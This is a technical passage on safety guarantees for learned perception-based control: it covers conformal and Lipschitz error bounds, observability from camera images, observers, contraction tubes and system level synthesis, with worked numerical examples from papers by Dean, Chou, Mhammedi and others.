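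In another test with the car, the bound failed when the car first entered unfamiliar territory. The prediction errors lay outside the ellipsoid and came back inside only as new data arrived. More calibration data from familiar territory made this worse, because the new measurements had less influence on the quantile. Designers who use this method should allow an extra margin for the first seconds in a new region.

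### When the model predicts images or features

Some controllers learn a model that predicts the next camera image or the next feature vector (a short list of numbers that a network computes from an image). The formulas for the bounds still apply, but their constants are much harder to justify.

Covering the input space with data is difficult when the inputs are images. If each of the 786,432 numbers in a 512 × 512 colour image lies between 0 and 1 and the camera adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, two photographs from the same spot are about 12.5 apart. Collecting more photographs does not help, because the nearest one is still about that far away, so a Lipschitz bound never falls below about 12.5L. Weighted conformal prediction has the same problem. With ρ = 0.5 and 4,000 calibration photographs from exactly the right spot, the rescaled weight of the new point is still about 0.6.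 The method assumes that the new point's error is infinite, so q is infinite for every η below about 0.6. With ρ close to 1, all weights are nearly equal and the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction.

The kernel is also difficult to choose. With a length scale of 5, the squared exponential kernel gives two photographs from the same spot a similarity of only 0.04, so the model can hardly learn from one about the other. A length scale of 100 raises this to 0.99. At that length scale, adding a high-contrast post of 20 by 20 pixels in front of the vehicle lowers the similarity to no less than 0.94, while a lighting change that shifts the pixel values by 0.1 gives a similarity of 0.67. The kernel therefore treats a small change in lighting as a larger difference than an obstacle, and a limit B on the norm restricts complexity in a sense that has little to do with driving.

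Feature vectors are short, which makes the input space easier to cover, but an error in them has no physical unit. Multiplying all features by ten makes the error ten times as large, although the model is just as accurate. A network that produces the same vector for every image makes the prediction error zero but is useless. Retraining the network also changes the function the model must learn, so earlier values of L, B and q no longer apply.

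Ordinary conformal prediction works best here, because it needs only one number per prediction. It can provide a valid guarantee that the feature error is below 0.3 in 90% of cases. A designer can calculate a stopping distance from an error of 0.3 m/s² in the braking rate, but to do so from a feature error of 0.3, they also need a limit on how many metres that error can represent. That limit is another Lipschitz constant, which finite data cannot certify either. Where the task allows it, a designer should therefore use the network to estimate distance and speed from the image and learn the dynamics in those variables. An engineer can then check the model error by measuring distances and times, and the image affects the proof only through the perception error.

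## Checking how much of the state one observation reveals

A controller that uses the state but has only a camera must estimate the state from images. Whether one image is enough depends on the sensor and the scene. A better neural network can't recover information that the image doesn't contain.

Invertibility, the fourth assumption in the first section, requires that a single observation determine the state, or at least a specified part of it. A system is observable if a sequence of observations, together with the inputs applied between them, determines the state.

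Suppose the vehicle approaching the wall has a camera that measures its distance d exactly. One reading does not determine the speed v. If the vehicle coasts at constant speed, the reading one interval Δt later is d − vΔt, so two readings determine both variables. The system is therefore observable, even though the map from state to observation is not invertible. This changes if the camera is replaced with a wheel encoder that measures only speed. If one vehicle starts 2 m farther from the wall than another and both always drive at the same speed, their encoders produce the same readings, so no history of readings determines the distance.

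Detectability, a weaker property that is often enough for control, requires any two trajectories to converge if they produce the same observations forever. The encoder fails this test too, because the two vehicles stay 2 m apart.

### What a single image leaves out

Speed is the part of the state most often missing from a single observation, because a sharp photograph doesn't show it or rates of rotation. Barrier functions for machines with inertia usually include a speed or rotation rate, because the machine needs time to stop or right itself. A robot with only a camera therefore rarely satisfies invertibility for the whole state.

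Different places can also look alike. Suppose a corridor has identical doors 5 m apart and the camera faces sideways. The image at 2 m from the end matches the image at 7 m. A network trained to minimise the squared error learns to output the average of the labels for an image. If both places are equally common in the training data, it outputs 4.5 m, which is wrong by 2.5 m in both. More training data won't reduce this error, but using earlier images can if the vehicle has passed a distinctive sign and kept track of the doors since.

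A parked van can hide a pedestrian. The image is then the same whether or not anyone is there, yet the pedestrian's position is part of the state because safety depends on it. If the camera saw the pedestrian two seconds ago, and they walk at no more than 1.5 m/s, they are now within 3 m of that spot. If it never saw them, no sequence of images determines where they are, and the designer has to assume the worst. For example, suppose a stationary obstacle lies just beyond the visible floor. With 3.25 m of visible floor and a clearance of 1 m, the vehicle at the wall may drive at no more than 3 m/s.

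Friction and payload usually can't be determined from one image, and at constant speed a sequence of images may not reveal them either. They affect the observations only when the vehicle brakes or accelerates, so observability can depend on the inputs. Suppose the brakes slow the vehicle at either 2 or 1.5 m/s², and each distance reading may be off by 5 cm. After t seconds of full braking, the two cases differ in position by t²/4 metres. A reading is certain to distinguish them only once this difference exceeds 10 cm, which takes 0.63 s even if the initial distance and speed are known exactly. At 3 m/s the vehicle travels about 1.5 m in that time. It is safer to test the brakes well before the wall, or to treat friction as bounded model error.

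Recorded data can expose some of these gaps. One check is to search for nearly identical images with very different states. A pair of identical images from different states disproves invertibility, but failing to find such a pair doesn't prove invertibility, since the recordings may include only one of the two states. Another check is to train one network to estimate the state from single images and a second to estimate it from short sequences. If the second stays clearly more accurate for some variable as the data grow, single images probably lack information about that variable.

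### Speed from two frames

The obvious remedy for missing speed is to compare two images. Suppose a perception map gives the distance to within 5 cm and the frames are 0.1 s apart. If the first error is +5 cm and the second −5 cm, the change in distance is wrong by 10 cm, and the speed by

(0.05 + 0.05)/0.1 = 1 m/s.

A vehicle with an estimated speed of 3 m/s may therefore be moving at 4 m/s. At a braking rate of 2 m/s², this raises the stopping distance from 2.25 m to 4 m. If the controller relies on the estimate and starts braking 3.25 m from the wall, the vehicle would hit the wall at about 1.7 m/s. The speed estimate can be this far off because computing it divides a 5 cm position error by a short time interval.

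A constant perception error would cancel out because it would shift both distances by the same amount. But bounding the error's size doesn't limit how fast it changes, and a network's error can change abruptly between frames. A proof that uses only the 5 cm bound therefore has to allow for the full 1 m/s error.

Using frames that are further apart reduces the effect of the position errors but makes the speed estimate less current. With a gap of T seconds, the position errors contribute 0.1/T m/s to the speed error. The estimate is the average speed over the gap, and if the speed can change by 2 m/s each second, the current speed may differ from this average by up to T m/s. The total error, 0.1/T + T, is smallest at a gap of about 0.32 s, where it is 0.63 m/s. The stopping distance is then 3.3 m.

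The controller can do better because it knows which inputs it has applied. It can run an observer, a model copy corrected by each observation, like the one in the method of Mahmud and colleagues. Let r be the braking rate that the model predicts and y the distance from the perception map. An observer for the vehicle is

rate of change of d̂ = −v̂ + 2p(y − d̂)

rate of change of v̂ = −r − p²(y − d̂).

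If the wall is further away than the observer predicted, the vehicle must have been slower than estimated, so the second equation lowers v̂. The gain p sets how strongly the observer reacts. Let ε be the perception error bound and δ the largest error in the predicted braking rate. For a camera fast enough to count as continuous, and after the initial error has faded, the speed error is at most

0.74pε + 2δ/p.

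Raising the gain passes more of the perception error into the speed estimate but makes the estimate depend less on the model. With ε = 5 cm and δ = 0.1 m/s², the best gain is about 2.3 per second, and the speed error is at most 0.17 m/s. This reduces the stopping distance to 2.5 m. If δ is 0.5 m/s², as on the wet floor, the speed error can reach 0.38 m/s even with the best gain. Estimating the missing variable therefore requires a bound on the model error, so a designer can't determine the accuracy of the state estimate from the camera alone.

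Some methods instead define the observation as the last few images together, which can make it invertible in theory. But the inverse has a large Lipschitz constant, L_g from the first section, because with frames 0.1 s apart, an error of 5 cm in each position can produce a velocity error of 1 m/s. History is also needed when a network replaces physical variables with learned features.

### What theorems gain from a fully revealing observation

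Dean and colleagues' theorem for measurement-robust CBFs uses the strongest version of the assumption, that a single observation determines the whole state. The estimation error then depends only on the current state, so the proof needs no equation for how the error changes over time. An engineer can study this error one image at a time by comparing the network's output with a recorded state.

In Dean and colleagues' simulated Segway task, the camera alone doesn't meet this assumption, because the safe set depends on the pitch rate, which the camera model doesn't estimate. The theorem applies only if the observation also includes a measurement of that rate, such as from a gyroscope. They leave non-invertible observations, and the Kalman filters that could handle them, to future work.

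Learning theory uses the same assumption to limit how much data a learner needs. *Learning the Linear Quadratic Regulator from Nonlinear Observations* (Mhammedi, Foster and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine with linear dynamics x' = Ax + Du + w whose controller receives only images or similar observations. The learner does not know the matrices or the decoder, the function that recovers the state from an observation, but it is given a set of candidate decoders that includes the correct one. The central assumption is perfect decodability, which means that every possible observation belongs to exactly one state. The same state can still produce different observations at random, for instance because the lighting varies.

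The method first applies random inputs and trains a network to predict them from the image that follows. In the simplest case, the state starts at zero and after one step is x = u + w, where the input u and the disturbance w are independent and have the same normal distribution. Given x, the best guess for u is x/2. If the image determines x, the best guess from the image is also x/2, so the network learns the state up to a constant factor. With several variables, it learns the state up to a linear transformation, which is enough to design a controller. Without decodability, the network would learn an average over all states that fit the image, as with the corridor doors. The argument also requires normally distributed disturbances, since otherwise the best guess for u need not be linear in x.

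The reward for these assumptions is that the required number of trial runs doesn't depend on the number of pixels. It grows at most in proportion to

(n + m)¹⁶ T⁴ ln N / η⁶,

where n and m are the numbers of state variables and inputs, T is the length of a run, N is the number of candidate decoders, and η is the permitted excess cost. This is polynomial in the size of the state, but it's no guide to how much data to collect. For two state variables, one input, ten steps and η = 0.1, the expression is about 4 × 10¹⁷ before the factor ln N and a further constant that depends on the system.

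Noise that breaks decodability can make the problem far harder. Mhammedi and colleagues construct examples with one state variable, one input, one time step and only two candidate decoders, and add normally distributed noise to the observation. Up to a constant factor, any algorithm needs at least 2^((1/η)^(2/3)) runs to find a decoder with error η. Ignoring the constant, that is about 25 runs for η = 0.1, 3 million for η = 0.01 and 10³⁰ for η = 0.001. These are worst cases, in which the decoders become steeper as η shrinks. Linear observations avoid the difficulty, which is why a Kalman filter can cope with noisy sensors. The result is still a good reason to distrust claims that a method can learn an arbitrary decoder from noisy, ambiguous images with little data.

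Even with perfect decodability, a decoder trained under random inputs may fail once the new controller takes the machine to other states. Mhammedi and colleagues therefore train a separate decoder for each time step, using data the controller has produced up to that step. Instead of requiring a starting controller, the theorem assumes that the machine is stable without control. This excludes the balancing machine and, strictly speaking, the vehicle at the wall, whose position doesn't return to a target by itself. The theorem bounds the average cost but doesn't guarantee any safety constraint, such as clearance from the wall.

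In reinforcement learning, the block Markov decision process is a related model for systems with a finite number of hidden states. Each observation can come from only one hidden state, so this model also assumes perfect decodability. Mhammedi and colleagues note that dividing a continuous state into blocks quickly runs into the curse of dimensionality, because the number of blocks grows exponentially with the number of variables.

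In a multi-step decodable process, the last k observations and the inputs between them determine the state, although one observation alone may not. The missing speed can be recovered this way if the position readings are exact. But the learner must handle many more cases. With five possible inputs, a window of three observations can contain 25 different input sequences, and a window of ten about two million. Decodability over a short window is also a stronger property than observability in general. The vehicle in the corridor, for example, may have passed the last distinctive sign a minute ago, too early for a short window to include it.

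### Inverting only the visible variables

*Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) requires invertibility only for the variables that an image shows. A network estimates these, an observer estimates the rest, and a planner accounts for the errors of both. For a car whose state is its position, heading and speed, the network estimates the position and heading, and the observer estimates the speed.

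The designer supplies the list of visible variables. The network also receives a description of the scene, such as the positions of the obstacles. This description helps when places look alike, because an obstacle that fills the view can help locate the car only if the network knows where the obstacle is.

Chou and colleagues' observer has to compare only three numbers, the position and heading estimated by the network, and its correction has the same form as in the vehicle's observer above. They reject the alternative of predicting the next image and comparing it with the real one, because accurate prediction of thousands of pixel values is hard to learn and the derivatives of such a network would make the observer difficult to design.

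The training data also become easier to collect. The network's output doesn't depend on speed, so the training images need to cover positions, headings and obstacle layouts but not the range of speeds.

### Contraction and the two error equations

The proof uses contraction. A controlled system is contracting if any two of its trajectories approach each other at an exponential rate. For example, if dx/dt = −2x + r(t), the difference between two trajectories shrinks at rate 2 for any external signal r, because r cancels when one equation is subtracted from the other. A Lyapunov function usually establishes convergence to one target, whereas contraction establishes convergence to any planned trajectory that the system can follow. A planner can therefore compare thousands of paths without a new stability proof for each.

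When the state has several variables, the ordinary distance between two trajectories may grow before it shrinks. For example, a car at its planned position but moving 0.5 m/s too fast first moves away from its plan. A contraction metric measures distance by weighting the errors in the variables, and combinations of those errors, so that the distance decreases from the start. If the weights vary with the state, the distance between two states is the length of the shortest path between them, much like distance on a curved surface.

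Chou and colleagues use two metrics. The control metric gives the tracking distance d_c between the planned state and the true state, which the controller would reduce at rate λ_c if it received the true state. The observer metric gives the estimation distance d_e between the true state and the estimate, which the observer reduces at rate λ_e when there is no error in the model or the perception. With errors, the two distances satisfy

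rate of change of d_c ≤ −λ_c d_c + L d_e + a

rate of change of d_e ≤ κ d_c − λ_e d_e + b.

In matrix form, the two-by-two matrix has the rows (−λ_c, L) and (κ, −λ_e), and it multiplies the vector (d_c, d_e).

The constant a comes from disturbances in the dynamics. The constant b combines the effect of those disturbances on the estimate with sensor noise and perception error. The term L d_e accounts for the controller acting on a wrong estimate. Chou and colleagues calculate this term by comparing the applied input with the nearest input that would still bring the true state towards the plan at the required rate. This gives a smaller L than comparing it with the input the controller would have chosen for the true state, because an input can differ from that one and still achieve the required rate.

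The coupling κ depends on how one bounds the perception error, for which the paper offers three options:

- A single bound for the whole training region. It is simple, but one bad spot raises it everywhere.
- The error at a nearby training point plus a Lipschitz constant times the distance to it. Since the true state may be anywhere in the tube, this bound grows with d_c, which makes κ positive.
- The largest training error inside the tube plus a fixed allowance for gaps in the data. This suits wide tubes, and κ is zero.

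When κ is zero, the estimation distance settles at or below b/λ_e, and the tracking distance settles at or below (a + Lb/λ_e)/λ_c. When κ is positive, a car that strays from its plan may perceive its surroundings less accurately, which can make it stray further. The bounds stay finite over a long run only if λ_c λ_e is greater than Lκ.

For the simulated car, λ_c = 2.5, λ_e = 0.6 and L = 3.28, so each unit of estimation distance can add as much as 1.3 units of tracking distance. Even with perfect perception, the allowed disturbance of 0.05 in the dynamics would let d_e settle at 0.19 and d_c at 0.275 on a long enough path. More than 90% of that tracking distance comes from the estimation error, because the observer corrects errors slowly. In the direction the control metric weights least, a tracking distance of 0.275 corresponds to an error of about 1, counting a metre, a radian and a metre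 per second as equal. This is a large error for a driving area 5 m wide.

The planner builds a tree of short, randomly chosen motions. For each motion, it integrates the two inequalities to get one tube for the true state and another for the estimate. It keeps the motion only if the tube for the true state is clear of obstacles and both tubes stay within the trusted domain, the region where the network has training data and both metrics are valid. It also rejects motions whose error bounds exceed the range for which L was estimated.

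### Results for the car, the quadrotor and the arm

The car in the 2022 simulation had a forward-facing camera that produced 48 × 48 colour and depth images, a total of 9,216 numbers per observation. It drove among five obstacles whose sideways positions changed from trial to trial. The network learned from 250,000 data points, which is sparse coverage for a problem with eight dimensions (three visible variables and five obstacle positions). A regular grid of that many points would have fewer than five values in each dimension.

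Chou and colleagues planned paths for 150 start-goal pairs and compared their method with two simpler planners that used the same controller and observer. With the full method, the car and its estimate stayed in their tubes in all 150 trials. A planner that assumed perfect knowledge of the state computed tubes that were too narrow, and the car left them in 60 trials. With a planner that ignored the trusted domain, the car left its tube in 90 trials. In one of these, the planned path left the region covered by the training images, the network's error rose, the state estimate diverged, and the car crashed.

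Both simpler planners caused crashes, but leaving a tube doesn't always mean a collision, so 60 and 90 are not crash counts. With no failures in 150 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence. Planning took 2.5 minutes on average and ran before the car set off, so the method as tested can't react to a new obstacle.

In a similar test, a simulated quadrotor flew in a vertical plane, and each image showed three of its six state variables. The quadrotor stayed in its tubes in all 150 trials with the full method. It left its tracking tube in 61 trials when the planner ignored the trusted domain and in 142 when the planner assumed perfect state knowledge. Estimation error mattered much more for the quadrotor than for the car, so a margin that worked on a ground vehicle may be too small for a quadrotor.

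The third test showed that a robot can act to improve its measurements. A simulated arm held a toy duck at an unknown orientation and had to determine each of its three angles to within 0.1 radians from camera images. The arm succeeded in all 100 trials when the planner chose motions that brought the duck into places with low perception error. When it kept still for the same length of time, it succeeded in seven. The planner that ignored the trusted domain succeeded in 79, and in one of its failures it moved the arm so close to the camera that the duck left the picture.

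### What the method still assumes

The method removes the need to read the whole state from one image, but several other assumptions remain.

The dynamics must be known, apart from a disturbance with a known bound. Only the perception is learned, so a user with a learned dynamics model has to obtain the disturbance bound using one of the methods in the previous section. The system must also be detectable, and the planner needs bounds on the initial tracking and estimation errors.

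The list of visible variables must be correct. If a designer wrongly adds speed to the list, the network will learn to predict roughly the average speed in the training data for every image. The designer can detect this mistake by comparing the predictions with the labels, because the error for speed stays large however long the training lasts. But if every recording was made at nearly the same speed, the error will be small and the mistake will show only when the car drives faster.

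A controller metric and an observer metric must exist for the system. Chou and colleagues calculate both with sum-of-squares programming, a form of convex optimisation for polynomials, which works for polynomial dynamics with up to about 12 state variables. Linear dynamics allow a simpler calculation that works with more variables, and in the arm test it produced an observer metric for a system with 17. For larger nonlinear systems, a designer can learn the metrics instead, but learned metrics are harder to analyse. Requiring the metrics to exist is a substantial assumption, because the controller metric comes with a controller that can follow any planned path in the region. The method therefore moves the search for a starting controller to the design stage.

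The obstacle positions must be known while the car drives, since the network takes them as an input. The pedestrian behind the van isn't covered, because no one can give the network their position.

The training images must be free of noise and have exact state labels. Otherwise two images from the same state could have different perception errors, and the error would have no finite Lipschitz constant. Unlike a real camera, a simulator can provide such images and labels. All three experiments ran in simulation, with a network trained on images from the same simulator, so they don't show how large the perception error would be on a real car.

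The theorem also assumes that the estimated constants are correct. Chou and colleagues estimate L, the Lipschitz constants and the perception error bounds using extreme value theory, which reaches its stated confidence only in the limit of infinitely many samples. If three constants each hold with 95% probability and the samples are independent, all three hold with about 86% probability.

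## Bounding the error of a learned perception system

The tubes of Chou and colleagues contain the real trajectory only if the perception error stays within its bound everywhere inside them. Developers usually have the network's average error on a set of test images instead. A network with a very low average error can still make a feedback loop fail, because the controller's reaction to one image affects what the camera sees next.

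### Why a low average error does not protect a feedback loop

Suppose the balancing machine x' = 1.2x + u has the controller u = −0.7x̂, where a network estimates the deviation x from an image as x̂. The training images cover deviations between −1 and 1. Within this range the network is exact, except at 0.9, where it outputs 0. Outside the range it always outputs 0. If a disturbance pushes the machine to 0.9, a correct estimate would bring it back to 0.45 at the next step. With the faulty estimate, the controller does nothing and the deviation grows to 1.08. This is outside the training range, so the network keeps outputting 0 and the machine falls over.

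This network has an average error of zero on test images spread evenly over the training range, because a random draw will almost never hit the one faulty position. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) uses an example like this to show that a feedback loop needs a pointwise bound, which limits the error at every state in a region. A less artificial network might be wrong by 0.9 on one image in 10,000. Its average error would be only 0.00009, but at ten images a second it would make that 0.9 error about once every 17 minutes on average.

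In their simulations, a drone with a downward-facing camera estimated its position using a model trained on 2,000 images from circular flights with radii of 35 to 45 m. It could follow a slightly flattened circle whose shortest radius was 38 m. When the shortest radius was 32 m, the path left the region covered by the training images, the perception error grew, and the drone lost stability. It did not regain stability even when the position estimate briefly recovered. A simulated car failed even though its path lay inside the sampled region, because the training images did not cover enough headings.

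### How the error grows away from the training data

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, derive a condition that rules out this kind of failure. They assume that the error grows at a limited rate as the machine moves away from the states in its training data. Let R₀ be the largest perception error at a training state. At a distance s from the nearest training state, the error is then at most

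R₀ + S·s, for s up to r.

S is the limit on the slope of the error, and r is the radius within which that limit holds. This assumption is weaker than assuming a Lipschitz constant, because the limit applies only between each state and a nearby training state.

To estimate S, Dean and colleagues collect a second data set with many points around each training state and take the steepest slope they observe, Ŝ. The true slope may be steeper, so they add a correction:

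S ≤ Ŝ(1 + ε/τ) + Lε/τ.

Here ε is the largest distance from any state in the neighbourhood to a sampled point, and L is a Lipschitz constant of the error. The steepest slope must also occur at least a distance τ from the training state. For Ŝ = 0.4, ε = 0.02, τ = 0.2 and L = 0.6, the corrected slope is 0.5. The correction needs L, which cannot be certified from finite data, so the estimate of S depends on a smoothness assumption. The correction also needs many samples. With r = 1 and ε = 0.02, a grid has about 50 points around each training state for one state variable, and about 6.25 million for four.

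### System level synthesis

The other half of the argument is a limit on how far perception errors can push the machine. Engineers normally choose a controller and then calculate how the machine responds to disturbances and errors. In system level synthesis, the designer instead chooses the responses and then derives the controller from them.

If the dynamics are linear and the controller is a linear function of past measurements, the state at step k is a sum of the effects of earlier disturbances w and perception errors e:

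x_k = Σ [Φ_w(t) w_(k−t) + Φ_e(t) e_(k−t)], with t running from 1 to k.

Φ_e(t) is the effect that an error made t steps ago still has on the state. The designer must choose responses that satisfy a set of linear equations. For example, a disturbance always reaches the next state at full strength, because the controller has had no time to react. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the framework, proved that for any responses that satisfy these equations, there is a controller that produces them. Many limits on states and inputs become convex constraints on the responses, so standard software can solve the design problem. To keep the problem finite, the designer can require the responses to reach zero after a set number of steps.

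The gain ‖Φ‖ is the largest deviation that perception errors of size at most 1 can cause. With one state variable, it is the sum of the absolute values of all Φ_e(t), because in the worst case the effects of all the errors add up.

For the balancing machine with u = −k(x + e), the closed loop is

x' = (1.2 − k)x − ke + w.

An error changes the next state by −k times the error, the one after that by −k(1.2 − k) times the error, and so on. The gain is therefore k/(1 − |1.2 − k|), which is 1.4 for k = 0.7, 1.2 for k = 1.2, and 2.1 for k = 1.5. No linear controller has a gain below 1.2, because the equations for this machine require the sum of Φ_e(t)/1.2^t to equal −1, and the gain is smallest when the whole response is in the first step. A more unstable machine has a larger minimum gain, so it needs better perception.

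### Closing the loop

Let X be the largest distance from the training states during a run, and E the largest perception error. Let D be the distance the machine would reach with perfect perception, because of disturbances or because its path differs from the training path. Then

E ≤ R₀ + S·X, as long as X ≤ r,

X ≤ D + ‖Φ‖E.

Each inequality uses the quantity that the other one limits. Substituting E into the second inequality and solving for X gives

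X ≤ (D + ‖Φ‖R₀)/(1 − S‖Φ‖), provided that S‖Φ‖ is below 1.

The slope limit applies only up to r, so the right-hand side must not exceed r. Solving this requirement for the gain gives the condition of Dean and colleagues:

‖Φ‖ ≤ (1 − D/r)/(S + R₀/r).

Substituting X into the first inequality instead gives the error bound:

E ≤ (SD + R₀)/(1 − S‖Φ‖).

The error is small only if the state stays close, which in turn requires a small error. The argument is not circular, because the state at step k depends only on earlier errors. The proof can therefore start with a state inside the region and extend both bounds one step at a time.

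In their December 2019 text, Dean and colleagues print the numerator of the error bound as D + R₀, but the two inequalities give SD + R₀. The printed bound is safe but larger than necessary when S is below 1, and too small when S is above 1. With S = 2, D = 0.2, R₀ = 0.05 and a gain of 0.3, the inequalities allow an error of up to 1.125, while the printed formula gives 0.625.

Let S = 0.5, R₀ = 0.05, r = 1 and D = 0.2. The gain may then be at most 0.8/0.55 = 1.45. The balancing machine with k = 1.2 has a gain of 1.2, which is below this limit. If the training images show it upright, disturbances of up to 0.2 give D = 0.2. Its deviation is at most 0.26/0.4 = 0.65, and its perception error at most 0.15/0.4 = 0.375. The perception error can therefore be more than seven times the largest error at the training states.

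The controller affects D as well as the gain. With k = 0.7, the same disturbances add up to D = 0.4, which lowers the limit to 1.09. The gain is 1.4, so this controller fails the condition with the camera, although it is stable when it receives the true state.

If S rises to 0.8, the limit falls to 0.94, and no linear controller for this machine can satisfy it. Collecting images at all the states that disturbances can reach would reduce D to zero, but that would raise the limit only to 1.18, so the designer would have to lower R₀ or S by improving the network or the camera.

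Dean and colleagues show that the condition is sometimes no stricter than it needs to be. For a machine whose input sets its acceleration, with the controller that would be optimal for Gaussian noise, they construct a perception error with slope S = 1/‖Φ‖ for which the target is not asymptotically stable. The balancing machine gives a simpler example. If the network's error is always 0.9 times the deviation and k = 1.2, then x' = −1.2 × 0.9x = −1.08x, and the machine swings further with every step. With an error of 0.8 times the deviation, it would settle, though slowly. However, a real network with the same slope may err in less harmful ways, so failing the condition does not prove that the machine will fail.

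### The driving experiments and what they assume

Dean and colleagues tested the method in 2019 on two simulated tasks. One used 64 × 64 pixel images of a blurred white circle on a black background, and the other used 800 × 600 pixel dashboard images from the CARLA driving simulator. In both, the moving object was described by its position and velocity in each of two directions and had to follow a repeating path.

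For the circle, a linear function of the pixels estimated the position. For the car, the team tried two perception maps. The first, a convolutional neural network, needed about 30,000 training images. The second, visual odometry, compared each new image with a database of about 200 images with known positions and calculated the camera's position from how far matching features had shifted. For all three maps, the measured error grew with distance from the training data at a limited rate, as the theorem requires.

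The team ran 200 simulations and compared the new controllers with two standard designs. One combined a Kalman filter with the usual optimal gain, and the other minimised the worst-case deviation for sensor errors of a fixed maximum size. Both standard designs drove the vehicle away from the training data until perception and control failed, while the new controllers stayed close to the data. The worst-case design's failure shows that planning for a bounded error doesn't help if the bound stops holding when the vehicle leaves its path.

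The published plots show medians and quartiles of the tracking error, so a few bad runs could go unseen. Visual odometry can violate the smoothness assumption, since its error jumps when it matches the wrong features. Dean and colleagues still saw safe behaviour and suggest that their controller kept the car where such failures did not occur.

The theorem requires linear dynamics that the designer knows exactly apart from a bounded disturbance. A designer with a learned model has to include the model's error in the disturbance, which increases D. The training runs also used the true state to label the images and to steer the vehicle. A real vehicle therefore needs a starting controller and an external instrument such as motion capture before the method can begin.

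### How much data a pointwise bound needs

Dean and Recht show what it takes to obtain a pointwise bound from data. They use a simple estimator. It compares the current image with all training images, selects those within a distance b, and averages their position labels, giving closer images more weight. If s is the total weight of the selected images, then for any one image the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

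bL + σ√(ln(p²√s/δ)/s).

Here L limits how fast the position can change with the image, σ is the largest label error, and p is the number of measured variables. With a small b, the selected images come from almost the same place, but there are few of them to average out the label noise. For example, if bL = 0.1 m, σ = 0.5 m, p = 2 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.24 m for s = 100 and 0.17 m for s = 400. Everything except L can come from the data and the specification of the labelling sensor.

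In a feedback loop, the bound must hold for all images at once, so the training data must cover the whole region densely. With ten points per axis, this takes 100 samples for two variables and a million for six, such as the three coordinates and three angles of a camera. The number of pixels does not affect this count. Dean and Recht's theorem requires similarly steep growth in data. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the loss in performance from using the learned map instead of a perfect one shrinks as 1/T^(1/(p+4)), where T is the number of training samples and p is the number of variables. Halving this loss takes 64 times as much data for two variables and 1,024 times as much for six.

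These figures explain why the successful demonstrations stay near one path or vary only a few quantities. A planner can reduce the data needed by keeping the robot in a small region, as Chou and colleagues do with their trusted domain. Statistical estimates of rare errors can also require a lot of data. Dean and colleagues point out that conditional value at risk, the average over the worst cases, can take billions of samples to guarantee 99.999% reliability.

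### Where the labels come from

Every perception error in these formulas is a difference between the network's output and a label, so a bound can't be more accurate than the labels. If each label may be wrong by up to 0.01, R₀ must rise from 0.05 to 0.06. The effect on the slope is larger, because the label errors at two states 0.1 apart can change the measured slope by (0.01 + 0.01)/0.1 = 0.2. Adding this to S = 0.5 lowers the limit on the gain from 1.45 to 1.05, a limit the balancing machine cannot meet.

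Dean and Recht do not require exact labels. During training, their machine has a second position sensor with bounded, independent noise that averages to zero. Its readings label the images and feed a stabilising controller that drives the machine to randomly chosen places. Individual labels can be inaccurate because the estimator averages many of them.

A systematic error in the labels remains after averaging. If the software records each position 20 ms after the image and the vehicle always approaches the wall at 3 m/s, every label is 6 cm too close to the wall. The network learns this shift, and a test set with the same delay doesn't reveal it. Before calibrating a network, the engineer should park the vehicle at several distances from the wall, check the labels with a tape measure, and repeat some recordings at different speeds.

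### Learning a barrier function from demonstrations

The method of Dean and colleagues keeps the machine close to its training data, but it doesn't handle an arbitrary safe set or nonlinear dynamics. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, address both. Their robust output CBF starts from the inequality of measurement-robust CBFs and subtracts a further margin for model error. For a barrier function B, this margin is

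|∇B(x̂)|(Δ_F + Δ_G|u|),

where Δ_F and Δ_G bound the errors in the machine's own motion and in the effect of the input. A single inequality thus covers errors in both the model and the perception.

The method learns B from recordings of an expert who stays safe. It converts each recorded observation into an estimated state, and the region around these states is the candidate safe set. It then labels a layer around this region as unsafe, in practice by relabelling the recorded states at the edge of the data, so the recordings don't need to include crashes. An optimisation program searches for a smooth function that is positive well inside the region, negative in the layer, and satisfies the robust inequality with the expert's own input at every recorded point.

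Lipschitz constants extend these conditions to the states between the data points. If B must be at most −0.1 at the sampled points of the unsafe layer and has Lipschitz constant 2, every state in the layer must lie less than 5 cm from a sampled point. For the robust inequality, the requirement has the form

L_c L_y(ε + Δ) ≤ m.

L_y limits how fast the observation changes with the state, and L_c limits how fast the left side of the inequality changes with the observation. ε is the spacing of the demonstrations, Δ is the largest perception error, and m is the margin at the recorded points. With L_c L_y = 1, m = 0.3 and Δ = 0.2, a spacing of 0.1 is small enough. If Δ rises to 0.3, no number of demonstrations is enough. L_y is also large for cameras, because their images change abruptly with position.

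Lindemann and colleagues assume a perception error bound rather than deriving one. They also assume that each observation, which may be a short sequence of images, determines the state. For lane keeping in CARLA with dashboard images, they trained on a left turn and tested on a different course. When the barrier function is a neural network, the guarantee also requires a Lipschitz constant for the network's gradient, and in 2021 they knew of no general way to estimate this constant except by sampling. Their algorithm replaces the hard constraints with penalties, so a user must check the theorem's conditions after training before citing it.

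### Conformal bounds on the perception error

Conformal prediction can use a set of labelled images to compute the missing bound on the perception system's error, which holds with a stated probability. Yang and colleagues applied it to perception in *Safe perception-based control under stochastic sensor uncertainty using conformal prediction* (2023), a conference paper cited in *Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems* (2026).

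As with model error, a new controller breaks exchangeability. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, describes a method that uses a finite net of points and assumes that the sensor and the estimate change continuously. The vehicle at the wall shows how such an argument can work. Suppose an engineer parks it at distances 0.2 m apart, takes 99 images at each, and finds that the 90th smallest error is at most 0.25 m at every distance. Any position in between is within 0.1 m of a calibrated one. If the error changes by at most 0.5 m per metre of travel for the same sensor noise, the error bound there is 0.30 m. This bound holds with 90% probability at each position, however often the new controller visits it.

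This bound again requires a Lipschitz constant and a grid, now with 99 images at every grid point. As with conformal bounds on the model error, the 90% guarantee applies to a single prediction, not a whole run.

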